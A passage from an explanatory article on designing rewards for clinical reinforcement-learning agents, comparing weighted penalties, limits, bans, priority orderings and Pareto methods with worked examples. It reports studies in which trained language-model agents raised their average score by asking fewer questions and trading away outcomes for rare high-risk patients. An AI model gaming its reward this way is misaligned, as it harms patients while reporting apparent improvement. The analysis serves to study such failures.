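where T is the length of the stay in hours and the square bracket equals 1 or 0. Deaths counted up to 30 days after discharge. Policy A had w₂ = 0 and policy B had w₂ = 10 × w₁. Both agents used the same data and network design, and both had to stay close to doctors' doses, so the penalty was the only intended difference.

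The researchers then measured how closely doctors' doses had matched each policy in the 20% of stays they had set aside. A closer match with either policy was associated with less reported pain, but also with more deaths for policy A and fewer for policy B. The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses, for whom policy A tended to give high doses of opioids, while policy B gave less opioid and relied more on steady propofol.

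One would expect this if the first penalty had omitted a harm, but the evidence is weak. Romero-Hernández and Camara describe the effects as modest and warn that they may not be causal. They used simple rank correlations, which do not adjust for how ill patients were. Policy A's doses also resembled those doctors give to patients with more illnesses, so the patients whose treatment matched the policy may have been more likely to die anyway.

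The result for pain also raises doubts, because the link between agreement and low pain was stronger for policy B than for policy A. If both agents had optimised perfectly, policy A should have done at least as well on pain, because its only objective was to reduce pain. Either the training was imperfect or the correlations partly reflect differences between patients.

Policy B's penalty for death is also smaller than it looks. Romero-Hernández and Camara chose the factor of ten so that a death would outweigh any possible reduction in pain. This holds for a certain death, but the agent minimises the expected penalty, which weights a death by its probability. A rise of one percentage point in mortality adds 0.1 × w₁ to the expected penalty, as does a rise in average pain of a tenth of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, policy B would therefore accept one more death per 100 patients in return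 for lowering average pain by one point.

Discounting makes this rate worse in long stays. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99 per hour. At the start of a ten-day stay, a death at the end counts for about 0.91 × w₁, and maximum pain throughout the stay counts for about 0.38 × w₁. One point of pain throughout the stay therefore counts as much as about four percentage points of mortality. The penalty now includes pain, which it had omitted, but the weight on pain is questionable.

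### Rare cases in the average

The fourth failure can occur even if the penalty scores every patient correctly. If a share p of patients is at high risk, the average score is

(1 − p) × (score of the others) + p × (score of the high-risk patients).

If 1 in 30 patients is high-risk, a gain of 0.01 for each of the other patients offsets a loss of up to 0.29 for each high-risk patient, so the average does not show the harm.

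Murphy and Saenz tested for this in their language-model agents, which lose 0.03 for each question and then receive the utility of the action they choose. The agents worked on three tasks: reviewing requests for repeat prescriptions, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and dosing an anticoagulant. The researchers trained MedGemma, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 simulated cases per task. In training, the model generates eight conversations about the same case and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. *Outcome-only* training uses only the final score.

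In the main tests, the model had 12 conversations about each of 60 new cases. Because Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best possible policy, which they call the oracle. *Support* is the share of cases in which at least one of the 12 conversations scores within 0.03 of the oracle.

The table gives the results for chest and abdominal pain. The second and third rows are averages over three training runs, and the others are single runs.

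| Training | Mean value | High-risk value | High-risk support | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| With credit for information | 0.313 | 0.157 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, best point in training | 0.329 | 0.248 | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Separate phases, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training raised the mean value by 0.034 but lowered the value for high-risk cases by 0.062. Only 2 of the 60 cases were high-risk, so their losses barely affected the mean. The value for those cases could have fallen to about −0.92 before the mean stopped improving. Of the 0.034 gain, 0.02 came from the agent asking 0.7 fewer questions per case rather than from better decisions.

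For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, for example, the oracle asks four questions, orders emergency treatment and scores 0.83. In 6 of its 12 conversations about this patient, an agent with outcome-only training asked one question, admitted the patient without emergency treatment and scored 0.17.

Without the question penalties, utility is 0.95 for emergency treatment and 0.20 for admission, a difference of 0.75. If 2 patients in 60 need emergency treatment, recognising them raises average utility by 0.025 per patient. Asking every patient three more questions would lower it by 0.09. High-risk cases alone therefore give the agent little incentive to ask more. The benefit of the extra questions outweighs their penalty because they also improve decisions about moderate cases, and the oracle asks 3.9 questions on average.

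### Fewer questions before choosing an anticoagulant

In the anticoagulant task, 6 of the 60 test patients had a high risk of clots. Outcome-only training had the opposite effect on this rare group, raising their value from 0.396 to 0.627. The mean value rose from −0.022 to −0.012, and the average number of questions fell from 2.76 to 1.40.

Murphy and Saenz do not list the value for the other 54 patients, but it follows from their figures:

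- before training: (60 × −0.022 − 6 × 0.396) / 54 = −0.068
- after training: (60 × −0.012 − 6 × 0.627) / 54 = −0.083

Nine patients in ten therefore had slightly worse results, although both the mean and the high-clot value improved. Murphy and Saenz attribute the high-clot gain to an aggressive policy that chose treatment on little information. Such a policy helps patients who need strong anticoagulation but endangers those who bleed easily. The published results do not separate patients by bleeding risk, so they do not show which patients did worse.

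The mean rose only because the agent asked fewer questions. It asked 1.36 fewer per patient, which reduced the penalty for questions by 0.041, while the mean rose by 0.010. Excluding this penalty, the average utility of the chosen treatments fell from 0.061 to 0.030. The small penalty for each question was meant to discourage unnecessary ones, but it led the agent to choose worse treatments.

### Giving credit for information

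To counter this, Murphy and Saenz added a reward for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when the agent's information settles the patient's condition and highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. The training reward became

U − 0.03 × (number of questions) + λ × (entropy before the questions − entropy after them),

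where λ sets the size of the credit. They left the credit out when they tested the agents.

If two conditions are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. An answer that makes one of them 90% likely lowers it by 0.37, to 0.33. With λ = 0.1, the credit is 0.037, slightly more than the penalty for asking the question. A typical useful question in the anticoagulant task reduced entropy by about 0.33, so λ has to be at least 0.09 for the credit to offset the penalty for asking.

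In the pain task, with λ = 0.2, the credit raised the mean value to 0.313, from 0.285 with outcome-only training. The clearest gain was among the 35 patients at moderate risk, for whom support rose from 0.38 to 0.67. The agents still asked only about half as many questions as the oracle.

Murphy and Saenz tried three sizes of credit in the anticoagulant task. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results.

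| Training | Questions | Conversations with one question | Mean value | High-clot value | Mean before question costs | Value for the other 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.396 | 0.061 | −0.068 |
| Outcome-only | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.627 | 0.030 | −0.083 |
| λ = 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.825 | 0.027 | −0.103 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.556 | 0.044 | −0.102 |
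| λ = 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.446 | 0.032 | −0.151 |

The smallest credit was too low to stop the agent from cutting questions, and the largest made it ask more than the oracle, which averaged 3.0 questions on these cases. At λ = 0.1, which Murphy and Saenz consider the best-calibrated setting, the average was close to the oracle's because some conversations were too short and others too long. 62% of them contained a single question, so the rest must have averaged more than five, in a task with only six findings to ask about.

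None of the trained agents chose treatments as well as the untrained model, even before subtracting question costs. This is partly because asking questions can add little value in this task. The oracle's value is only 0.075 higher than that of always choosing the single best treatment, compared with 0.161 in the pain task.

The credit also rewards questions that reduce uncertainty without affecting the choice of treatment. Murphy and Saenz suggest rewarding questions by their effect on the decision instead. The formula can even penalise an important discovery. Suppose a patient seems 95% likely to be at low risk, and one answer lowers that probability to 50%. The entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.69, so at λ = 0.1 the agent loses 0.049, in addition to what it loses for asking the question. Averaged over all possible answers, a question never loses credit. But training compares conversations about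 the same patient, and for this patient the conversations in which the agent missed the warning sign would keep more of the credit.

The "separate phases" method in the earlier table trains the agent in turn to gather information and to choose an action. At its best point, it reached the oracle's standard at least once for both high-risk patients, but support among patients who were not very ill had fallen from 0.48 to 0.04. By the end of training, the advantage for high-risk patients had disappeared, and the agent asked too many questions of those who were not very ill.

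### Starting from good examples

Developers usually train a language model on worked examples before they use reinforcement learning, but in the prescription task this did not protect the rare cases. Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on 800 example conversations, which raised its high-risk value from 0.151 to 0.195, although the extra questions lowered the mean from 0.386 to 0.318. Outcome-only training then raised the mean to 0.431 but cut the high-risk value to 0.032, well below that of the untrained model. With the information credit, the high-risk value ended at 0.043.

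The example conversations had raised high-risk support from 0 to 1.00. It stayed at 1.00 after both kinds of reinforcement learning because at least one of the 12 conversations about each patient still went well. A real patient gets only one conversation, so support is weak evidence of safety in use.

The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning could make up for missing training examples. They removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the pain task and tested the model on 200 cases, 14 of them high-risk. Its mean value was 0.337, but its high-risk value was −0.285. Further training with the information credit raised the high-risk value to 0.092, but high-risk support fell from 1.00 to 0.14 and the mean fell to 0.236. The model now made fewer terrible decisions about high-risk patients, but it also made almost no excellent ones. When the researchers removed all the high-risk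 examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so later training had no successful conversation to reinforce.

These experiments show how training can go wrong, but not how often it would with real patients. The cases are synthetic, every answer is a simple yes or no, and no clinician has validated the utilities. The high-risk results in the main pain experiment come from two patients, and the difference in high-risk support comes from one of them, whom one of the three outcome-only runs failed. (The text gives that support as 0.038 in one place, but an average over two patients and three runs must be a multiple of one-sixth, which fits the 0.33 in the tables.) The anticoagulant and prescription experiments used one training run each, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Murphy and Saenz also used the test cases to pick the best point for the separate-phase agent, which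 makes its results look better than they should.

### Whether the single number is at fault

A defender of single rewards can accept all these results and attribute the failures to poor reward design. The heparin agent chooses the reduced dose once bleeding has the right weight. The safer sedation policy also learned from a single reward, with an added term for death. Separate rewards can be badly specified too. Cheng and colleagues' testing agent had four, and one of them still discouraged useful tests. Murphy and Saenz take a similar view, and conclude that the reward should represent more of the procedure, not that such rewards are unsuitable for clinical agents.

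The oracle is the best evidence for this reply. It maximises the same score that outcome-only training uses, and it asks roughly four questions in the pain task. Careful questioning therefore earned a higher score, but the training failed to produce it. Changing the utilities would not necessarily have helped, but more high-risk examples or better feedback on each question might have.

The reply is less convincing about harms that fall on a few patients. To make outcome-only training look worse than no training in the pain task, a designer would have to give each high-risk patient about 17 times the weight of any other. A single number can include that weight, but the weight needed depends on how many high-risk patients are in the test set and how much everyone else gains, so it would be wrong for a hospital with a different mix of patients.

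A single total also makes the failures hard to distinguish. The anticoagulant agent's mean rose by 0.010, which could have meant better dosing. Only the separate figures for questions, high-clot patients and everyone else show that its dosing got worse. A designer can track these figures during training, but the agent still learns only from the total, in which a gain on one figure can offset a loss on another.

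## Methods that keep the harms separate

Designers can control how an agent trades one harm for another by limiting one harm, forbidding certain treatments, ranking the harms by priority, or working out the possible trade-offs and leaving the choice to a doctor or patient.

### A limit on one harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* gives the agent one quantity to optimise and a limit on another. For the example patient with sepsis and atrial fibrillation, a designer might have the agent minimise the risk of organ failure plus the risk of stroke, while keeping the risk of major bleeding at or below 0.05.

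| Option | Organ failure + stroke | Major bleeding | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heparin | 0.360 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Reduced dose | 0.315 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Full dose | 0.290 | 0.10 | No |

The full dose has the lowest combined risk but exceeds the limit, so the agent chooses the reduced dose. The designer did not have to say how many bleeds are as bad as one stroke.

With three options, anyone can read the answer from the table. For larger problems, the standard method replaces the limit with an adjustable penalty. It minimises the *Lagrangian*,

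L = organ failure + stroke + λ × (bleeding − 0.05),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is zero or positive. The algorithm finds the policy with the lowest L, then raises λ if that policy causes too much bleeding and lowers it if bleeding is below the limit. For the example patient, L is

- no heparin: 0.360 − 0.03λ
- reduced dose: 0.315
- full dose: 0.290 + 0.05λ

At λ = 0, the full dose has the lowest value, but its bleeding risk is over the limit, so λ rises. When λ is between 0.5 and 1.5, the reduced dose has the lowest value. Its bleeding risk is exactly 0.05, so the algorithm stops adjusting λ.

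The term −0.05λ is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the choice. The rest is a weighted sum in which bleeding has weight λ, and any λ from 0.5 to 1.5 leads to the same dose. The limit therefore acts as a weight on bleeding, which the algorithm finds without the designer ever seeing it.

A limit and a fixed weight can still lead to different doses for other patients. Suppose a second patient has the same risks of organ failure and bleeding, but stroke risks of 0.20 without heparin, 0.10 on the reduced dose and 0.04 on the full dose. A bleeding limit of 0.05 for each patient again leads to the reduced dose, which now corresponds to a bleeding weight between 1.4 and 4. With a bleeding weight of 1, the agent would give the full dose, which the limit rules out however many strokes it would prevent. Compared with the reduced dose, the full dose would prevent 60 more strokes and 10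 more cases of organ failure per 1,000 patients, but cause 50 more bleeds.

### Whose risk the limit covers

Most algorithms for constrained problems limit the average harm over all patients. An average risk of 5% can mean a 5% risk for everyone, or a 1% risk for nine patients in ten and a 41% risk for the tenth. A limit on the average can therefore hide harm to a small group, just as an average reward can.

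An average limit can also lead to different treatment for identical patients. If the designer raises the bleeding limit to 0.06, the best solution is to give the full dose to one patient in five, chosen at random, and the reduced dose to the rest. The average bleeding risk is then exactly 0.06, and the combined risk of organ failure and stroke falls from 0.315 to 0.310. To avoid this, the designer has to apply the limit to each patient, but some patients will have a bleeding risk above it even without heparin, and the designer needs a separate rule for them.

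Discounting can unintentionally loosen a limit on harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bleed 20 steps after the first decision counts as 0.82 of a bleed. If all bleeds came at that step, a limit of 0.05 on discounted bleeding would allow a true risk of about 0.061. The designer can avoid this by leaving the harm undiscounted, even if the reward is discounted.

### Forbidden actions

A limit on expected bleeding does not rule out any particular dose. Zhao warns that such limits may not be enough when a violation is rare but severe, and that clinical systems may need guardrails on individual actions. For example, a hospital might want an agent never to recommend heparin soon after a brain bleed.

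The designer can forbid an action by removing it from the agent's list before the agent chooses. In the update rule r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), the maximum then covers only the permitted actions. The agent cannot select a forbidden action, however high its estimate of that action's value.

A large negative reward is weaker than a hard exclusion because the agent can still accept the penalty in return for a larger expected benefit. Zhao argues that hard clinical exclusions should not be encoded only as penalties. For example, the language-model sepsis agent that is penalized for violating guidelines will still violate one if it estimates that doing so lowers the risk of death by more than about 33 percentage points. There may be no treatment that effective, but the agent acts on its estimates, which are least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

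Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would prevent that exchange, but the agent would then withhold heparin from many patients who could safely take it. If the agent estimates a 2% chance that a patient has had a brain bleed, giving the drug has an expected penalty of 20 points, more than almost any benefit could offset. Very large penalties also make training unstable. Designers can prevent this by limiting the size of the reward, as that sepsis agent's designers did, but the limit shrinks the penalty again.

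Some researchers forbid actions that have too little evidence in the records. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) restricted a sepsis agent to treatments that doctors had given at least five times to patients in the same state. This keeps the agent away from untested treatments, but it can still choose a harmful dose that doctors often gave.

A ban works only if the agent has the information to apply it. It fails if the brain bleed appears only in a billing code that the hospital adds after discharge. Most clinical rules also have exceptions. Doctors give heparin to some patients with a brain bleed, for instance when a clot in the brain's veins caused it, so they must be able to override the ban. Finally, a ban does not help the agent choose among the treatments it still allows.

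### Priority orderings

A *lexicographic* ordering ranks the harms by importance. The agent compares options on the most important harm first and uses the next harm only to break ties. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* cites earlier work that used such orderings to design control software with performance guarantees.

Applied strictly, the method is too extreme for the heparin patient. If stroke comes first, the agent selects the full dose because its stroke risk of 0.02 is the lowest, and it would still do so if the dose's bleeding risk were 0.90. Designers therefore add a tolerance. The agent keeps every option whose stroke risk is within the tolerance of the lowest, then chooses the one with the lowest bleeding risk.

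| Tolerance on stroke risk | Options kept | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Full dose | Full dose |
| 0.02 | Reduced dose, full dose | Reduced dose |
| 0.04 | All three | No heparin |

The ranking is the same in every row, but changing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the dose, which changes the outcome for 50 patients in 1,000 who would have had a major bleed. The tolerance deserves as much scrutiny as a weight, although it looks like a technical setting. Organ failure, ranked third, has no influence here because no two options have the same bleeding risk.

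Another odd consequence of a tolerance is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the treatment. With a tolerance of 0.018, the agent chooses the reduced dose, which has a stroke risk of 0.035. If the excessive dose from the previous section is added, with a stroke risk of 0.015 and a bleeding risk of 0.60, the lowest available stroke risk becomes 0.015, and the agent keeps only options at or below 0.033. This excludes the reduced dose, so the agent switches to the full dose. With a weighted sum, adding an option that the agent rejects never changes its choice.

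### Pareto-optimal policies

Limits, bans and priorities all require the designer to settle the trade-off before training. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* postpones that decision. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) write in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that usually no single policy can be best on every objective, so the aim is to find all the Pareto-optimal policies, those that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

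The blood-test agent that Cheng and colleagues describe in *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (2018) estimates a separate value for each of its rewards. At each round of training, it discards an action only if some alternative is better on every reward. An action that is far worse on three rewards and slightly better on the fourth is therefore kept.

This caution means the filter can keep a Pareto-optimal treatment that no doctor would consider. In the heparin example, it keeps even the excessive dose, because that dose has the lowest risks of organ failure and stroke. The method therefore needs a limit or a ban alongside it.

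The filter also becomes less useful as the number of harms grows. If 25 treatments had random, independent risks, an average of about 4 would be undominated on two harms, 8 on three and 13 on four. Real risks are not independent, so the numbers will differ, but each added harm is another on which a treatment can do better than the others and so remain undominated.

Drago and colleagues apply the same idea to learning from comparisons. Researchers often discard a pair of courses if the judge cannot decide which went better. The new method also lets the judge call the courses equivalent or incomparable. Suppose one course is 3 units better on stroke and 3 units worse on bleeding. The usual Bradley–Terry model adds these differences, gets zero, and predicts that the judge will prefer each course half the time. In the new model, the probability of "incomparable" rises with the spread between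 the two differences, and with plausible settings it is about 95% here.

The answer records a conflict between the harms that a forced choice would hide, but it makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they require has a convex training loss. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so any low point is the lowest. Without that guarantee, training can settle on a poor solution.

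### A policy that no weights select

A simple way to look for Pareto-optimal policies is to train an agent on one set of weights, then another, and collect the results. This can miss policies. Suppose that three policies lead to these numbers of harms per 100 patients:

| Policy | Bleeds | Strokes | Total with weight w on bleeds and 1 − w on strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6w |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 + w |
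| C | 8 | 2 | 2 + 6w |

Neither A nor C dominates B, because B has fewer strokes than A and fewer bleeds than C. B has the lowest total only if 5 + w is at most 8 − 6w, which requires w to be at most 0.43. It must also be at most 2 + 6w, which requires w to be at least 0.6. No weight meets both conditions, so an agent trained on a weighted sum will never choose B.

A patient might still want B, because it is the only option for someone who can accept a 6% risk of either harm but not an 8% risk. A separate limit on each harm would select B, as would a formula that adds the squares of the two percentages (61 for B and 68 for each of the others).

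However, curved formulas like this are hard to use in training. *Deep multi-objective reinforcement learning for utility-based infrastructural maintenance optimization* points out that a nonlinear utility invalidates the Bellman equation, the rule that lets an agent add the reward it has just received to the value of what comes next. If a patient accumulates 3 units of harm today and 3 tomorrow, the square of the total is 36, but the squares of the daily amounts add up to 18. The agent would have to track the harm so far and account for it in every later decision.

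### Choosing between two policies at random

Tossing a coin to choose between A and C for each patient gives an average of 5 bleeds and 5 strokes per 100 patients, which is one bleed fewer than B with no more strokes. B is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal once the agent may randomise. For the same reason, a Lagrangian method can fail to find B, as the weighted sum does. If the limit is 6 bleeds, the method does better than B by giving A to a third of patients and C to the rest, which leads to only 4 strokes.

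Choosing between the policies by coin toss could be defended in care, because every patient has the same 5% risk of each harm before the toss, and the toss is fair. Clinical trials also assign treatment at random, but their patients consent to it, and researchers randomise them because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. Here the risks are known, and the toss would assign some patients who dread a stroke to the policy with four times as many strokes.

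Asking patients would be better than randomising. If half of them prefer A and half prefer C, the averages are again 5 and 5, but each patient gets the treatment they wanted. Randomising is easier to defend when patients have no preference, or cannot express one and nobody can speak for them, although doctors might still find a random choice hard to explain to a family after a stroke.

Ruling out randomisation makes the search for a policy harder. A fixed policy always chooses the same action in the same state. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) shows that checking whether such a policy can reach a given combination of results is NP-complete, even with two objectives, so no known method is fast for every large problem.

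### Survival and length of stay in MIMIC-IV

An agent can learn to serve many preferences at once if it takes the weights on its objectives as an input. In *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, Bansal and Sharma (2025) tested this on intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, with survival and a short hospital stay as the two objectives. A doctor could in principle change the balance between them at the bedside without retraining the agent.

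They compared three agents that accept weights:

- *Conditioned CPQL* estimates the value of each treatment cautiously and takes the weights as extra inputs.
- *Adaptive CPQL* also lets the weights control how much influence other information has.
- *PEDA DT* is a decision transformer, which treats a course of treatment as a sequence, much as a language model treats text, and predicts the next treatment.

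None of the three baselines took weights as input. Behaviour cloning imitated doctors, while conservative Q-learning (CQL) and a double deep Q-network (DDQN) learned from a reward that weighted survival and length of stay at 0.5 each.

Bansal and Sharma scored every agent at 11 settings of the survival weight, from 0 to 1, using two methods of off-policy evaluation. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembles the agent's choices. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a model to predict the agent's return. The table shows five of the settings, with the width of the confidence interval for the transformer's WIS score in brackets.

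| Survival weight | PEDA DT, WIS | CQL, WIS | PEDA DT, FQE | DDQN, FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 (0.015) | 0.883 | 0.588 | 0.567 |
| 0.2 | 0.746 (0.149) | 0.883 | 0.612 | 0.569 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 (0.270) | 0.883 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| 0.8 | 0.912 (0.532) | 0.883 | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| 1 | 0.913 (0.621) | 0.883 | 0.529 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that the transformer offers more flexibility than the fixed baselines. It had the highest FQE score at 7 of the 11 settings, but on WIS it beat CQL at only 6. When only survival counts, the transformer leads on WIS but scores below DDQN on FQE, and its WIS interval is so wide that the lead is weak evidence. Both versions of CPQL had lower FQE scores than every baseline at every setting.

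CQL's WIS score stays at 0.883 as the weights change, which is strange. A fixed policy has one score for survival and one for length of stay, and its combined score should move linearly between them as the weights change. Behaviour cloning's score does this, falling from 0.904 to 0.045. CQL's score could stay constant only if its survival and length-of-stay scores were identical to three decimal places. DDQN's score is also constant, at 0.664. A few past patients may dominate these estimates.

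The benchmark also reports only the combined score at each setting. It does not show how survival and length of stay change as the weight moves from one to the other, which a doctor would need to know to use it. Bansal and Sharma do not specify which treatments the agents chose.

The objectives limit what researchers can learn from the benchmark about organ failure, bleeding and stroke. Length of stay stands for the use of hospital resources, so the agents weigh a patient's life against resource use. Zhao notes that rewarding a short stay can encourage early discharge, and a patient who dies early also has a short stay. Bleeding and stroke count in this benchmark only if they lead to death or a longer stay. The benchmark shows that researchers can train one agent for many preferences on hospital records, but it does not test whether such an agent can balance one bodily harm against another.

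### Showing which preferences favour each treatment

Doctors may find it easier to use a method that starts with the treatments. In 2012, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, proposed calculating, for each treatment, the range of weights that makes it the best choice. They call this inverse preference elicitation. With two rewards, the total is

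(1 − δ) × reward 1 + δ × reward 2,

where δ runs from 0 to 1. At the last decision, each treatment's value is a straight line in δ, and the best treatment changes where the lines cross. Earlier decisions take more work because the best later treatment also depends on δ, but the result still consists of straight pieces.

For the heparin patient, the output would include the finding that the reduced dose is best if a stroke is as bad as 0.4 to 2.7 bleeds, the range calculated earlier. A patient who says a stroke is as bad as "one or two" bleeds needs no further interview, because both answers fall within that range.

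Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, an 18-month American trial of drugs for schizophrenia in which patients could switch to a second drug if the first failed. They scored symptoms, body weight and quality of life as percentiles. For patients starting the trial, olanzapine was best if only symptoms mattered and ziprasidone if only body weight mattered. Among patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, risperidone was best for many preferences between these two extremes.

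When symptoms and body weight were the only outcomes, perphenazine and quetiapine were not the best first drug for any patient at any weighting. Once the researchers added quality of life, every drug was best for some patient at some weighting. The result therefore depends on which outcomes a designer includes, even when nobody fixes the weighting.

Lizotte and colleagues call a treatment dominated if no weighting of the outcomes makes it best. Policy B above would be dominated in this sense, although neither alternative is better on both harms. The method assumes that preferences are linear and stay the same throughout treatment, but a patient who gains a lot of weight on the first drug may care more about body weight when choosing the second. The analysis also gave no measure of uncertainty, so the boundaries between treatments look sharper than the data support.

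### Returning several treatments

Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, use a threshold for each outcome instead of weights. The threshold is the smallest difference that would matter to a doctor. Given two treatments, their rule recommends one alone if it is meaningfully better on at least one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. Otherwise it returns both.

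Applying this rule to each pair of heparin options, and leaving organ failure aside, gives the following results:

| Smallest stroke difference that matters | Smallest bleeding difference that matters | Options returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1 percentage point | All three |
| 2 points | 2 points | No heparin, reduced dose |
| 2 points | 4 points | Reduced dose |

The thresholds are easier to discuss than an exchange rate because a doctor can consider each harm separately, but they still influence the choice. If the designer raises the bleeding threshold from 2 to 4 points, "no heparin" is removed from the list, and a patient who fears bleeding would never hear about that option.

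In their analysis of CATIE, Laber and colleagues counted a difference of 5 percentile points as meaningful. Among 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, olanzapine improved symptoms by about 6.5 points compared with the other drugs but worsened body weight by about 8 points. The rule therefore returned both options for every patient, which reflects the trade-off but does not narrow the choice. The result is also uncertain, because the rule uses only the central estimate of the symptom benefit, and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 13 points.

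The rule narrowed the choice more for 56 patients whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms. It recommended clozapine alone for most of them and returned both options only for those with a low body weight, for whom weight gain would be more harmful.

Laber and colleagues also simulated what happens when a designer guesses a patient's preference wrongly. When most patients had one clearly best treatment, a single weighted outcome did well unless the weight was badly wrong. When the two outcomes favored different treatments for 80% of patients, a slightly wrong weight could do almost as badly as always picking the worst treatment in the returned set. A doctor who picked the best treatment from the set 75% of the time got fairly stable results in every case. This advantage depends on the 75% figure, which Laber and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

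Sequences of decisions complicate the method, because the value of the first drug depends on what the doctor chooses later. For the first decision in CATIE, the algorithm checked 61,659 possible rules for the second decision and kept any first treatment that at least one of them supported. This leaves doctors as much choice as possible, but can make the list long.

### Near-equal chances of survival

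Tang and colleagues' sepsis agent has a single reward, +100 for survival and −100 for death in hospital. It offers every treatment that is nearly as good as the best, so that the doctor can also consider side effects, cost and the patient's wishes, which the reward leaves out.

"Nearly as good" needs care when decisions follow one another. Suppose that the agent accepted any treatment whose value is within 5% of the best, assuming perfect treatment afterwards. If a doctor chose the weakest accepted treatment at each of 18 four-hourly steps, the value could fall to 0.95¹⁸, or 40% of the best. Tang and colleagues instead calculate the value of a set from its worst member, at this step and all later ones, and require

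worst-case value ≥ (1 − ζ) × best possible value,

where ζ is the margin.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on 20,940 patients from MIMIC-III. With a margin of 5%, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable treatment, and healthier patients had more options than sicker ones. Most of the alternatives were similar doses of fluid or vasopressor, but in some cases the agent rated very high doses of both as nearly equal to no treatment. They suggest that these patients were so ill that the choice made little difference. The records may also be too sparse to tell the two options apart. Either way, a list that includes both extremes would give a doctor little guidance.

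The margin also sets how much extra mortality is accepted in exchange for other benefits. If discounting is ignored, the best policy's estimated value of 91.6 corresponds to a mortality of 4.2%. Losing 5% of that value adds 2.3 percentage points, or 23 deaths per 1,000 patients, which is a large difference between treatments described as near-equivalent. On test records, the estimated value fell from 91.6 to 84.3 when the policy chose among the acceptable treatments. This 8% loss exceeds the margin, though a second estimator put the loss at about 3%. Because the margin is a percentage of the value, it allows a smaller increase in mortality for sicker patients, only half a percentage point at a mortality of 40%.

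For heparin, an agent trained on a survival reward with a margin would probably return all three doses, because too few bleeds or strokes are fatal for survival to differ much between them. The doctor would then have to weigh bleeding against stroke without the agent's help, unless it also displayed the estimated risk of each.

### Who makes the final choice

These methods show the trade-off between harms, so two doctors who disagree about a dose can tell whether they disagree about how likely each harm is or how much each one matters. Agents with one fixed reward do not show doctors this trade-off at the bedside. Neither does medR, which uses a Pareto frontier only to choose between rewards.

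Choosing between the options takes time and attention. A sepsis agent that acts every four hours makes six recommendations a day for each patient, so a doctor with ten patients would have to choose from up to 60 lists a day. Many doctors would probably take the first item, and the order of the list would then act as a hidden weight on the harms. Zhao notes that alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, can cause harm even when the model is accurate.

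Leaving the choice to the doctor also means using the doctor's values. In interviews about warfarin, doctors accepted fewer bleeds per prevented stroke than patients did, so giving the doctor a list of options does not ensure that the choice will reflect the patient's preference. Later methods include patients' preferences in the calculation, but *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* points out that these methods do not model conflicts between patients' preferences and those of the people who treat them.

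A hospital can reduce the burden by leaving only a few important decisions open. Whether to start an anticoagulant, and at what intensity, is worth discussing with the patient or family. The small dose changes that follow usually don't warrant a discussion, and an agent could make them within the agreed intensity, subject to a limit on bleeding and a list of forbidden actions.

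## How to test a penalty before trusting the policy

Designers can test some weights, limits and tolerances before training, using only the formula and rough estimates of risk. They should run these tests first, because a penalty that fails them isn't worth training on. Other tests need a trained policy and patient records.

### Stating the exchange rates in words

Designers of self-driving cars also combine several harms in one number, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for such rewards. One check uses two journeys that people can easily rank. In one, the car drives normally and crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. The designer adds up the rewards for each journey and compares the totals. Knox and colleagues could apply this check to nine published rewards, and seven gave the crash a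 higher total than staying parked.

A treatment reward can fail the same test. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) compares three rewards for sepsis. One subtracts the patient's NEWS2 vital-signs score, rescaled to 0–1, at each step, and subtracts 1 more if the patient dies. Luo writes that this avoids weighting several components by hand, but it still weights death against vital signs, because a death counts only as much as one step at the worst possible score. A patient who spends two steps at 0.8 and dies gets a total of −2.6, while one who spends ten steps at 0.4 and recovers gets −4.0. The patient who died gets the better total, even with a discount factor of 0.99.

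Liu and colleagues' heparin reward fails because it omits stroke. Two patients could both start with a SOFA score of 6. One has a stroke that paralyses an arm and leaves with a score of 2, while the other has no stroke and leaves with a score of 3. Without discounting, their rewards add up to 4 and 3, so the patient with the stroke counts as the better result.

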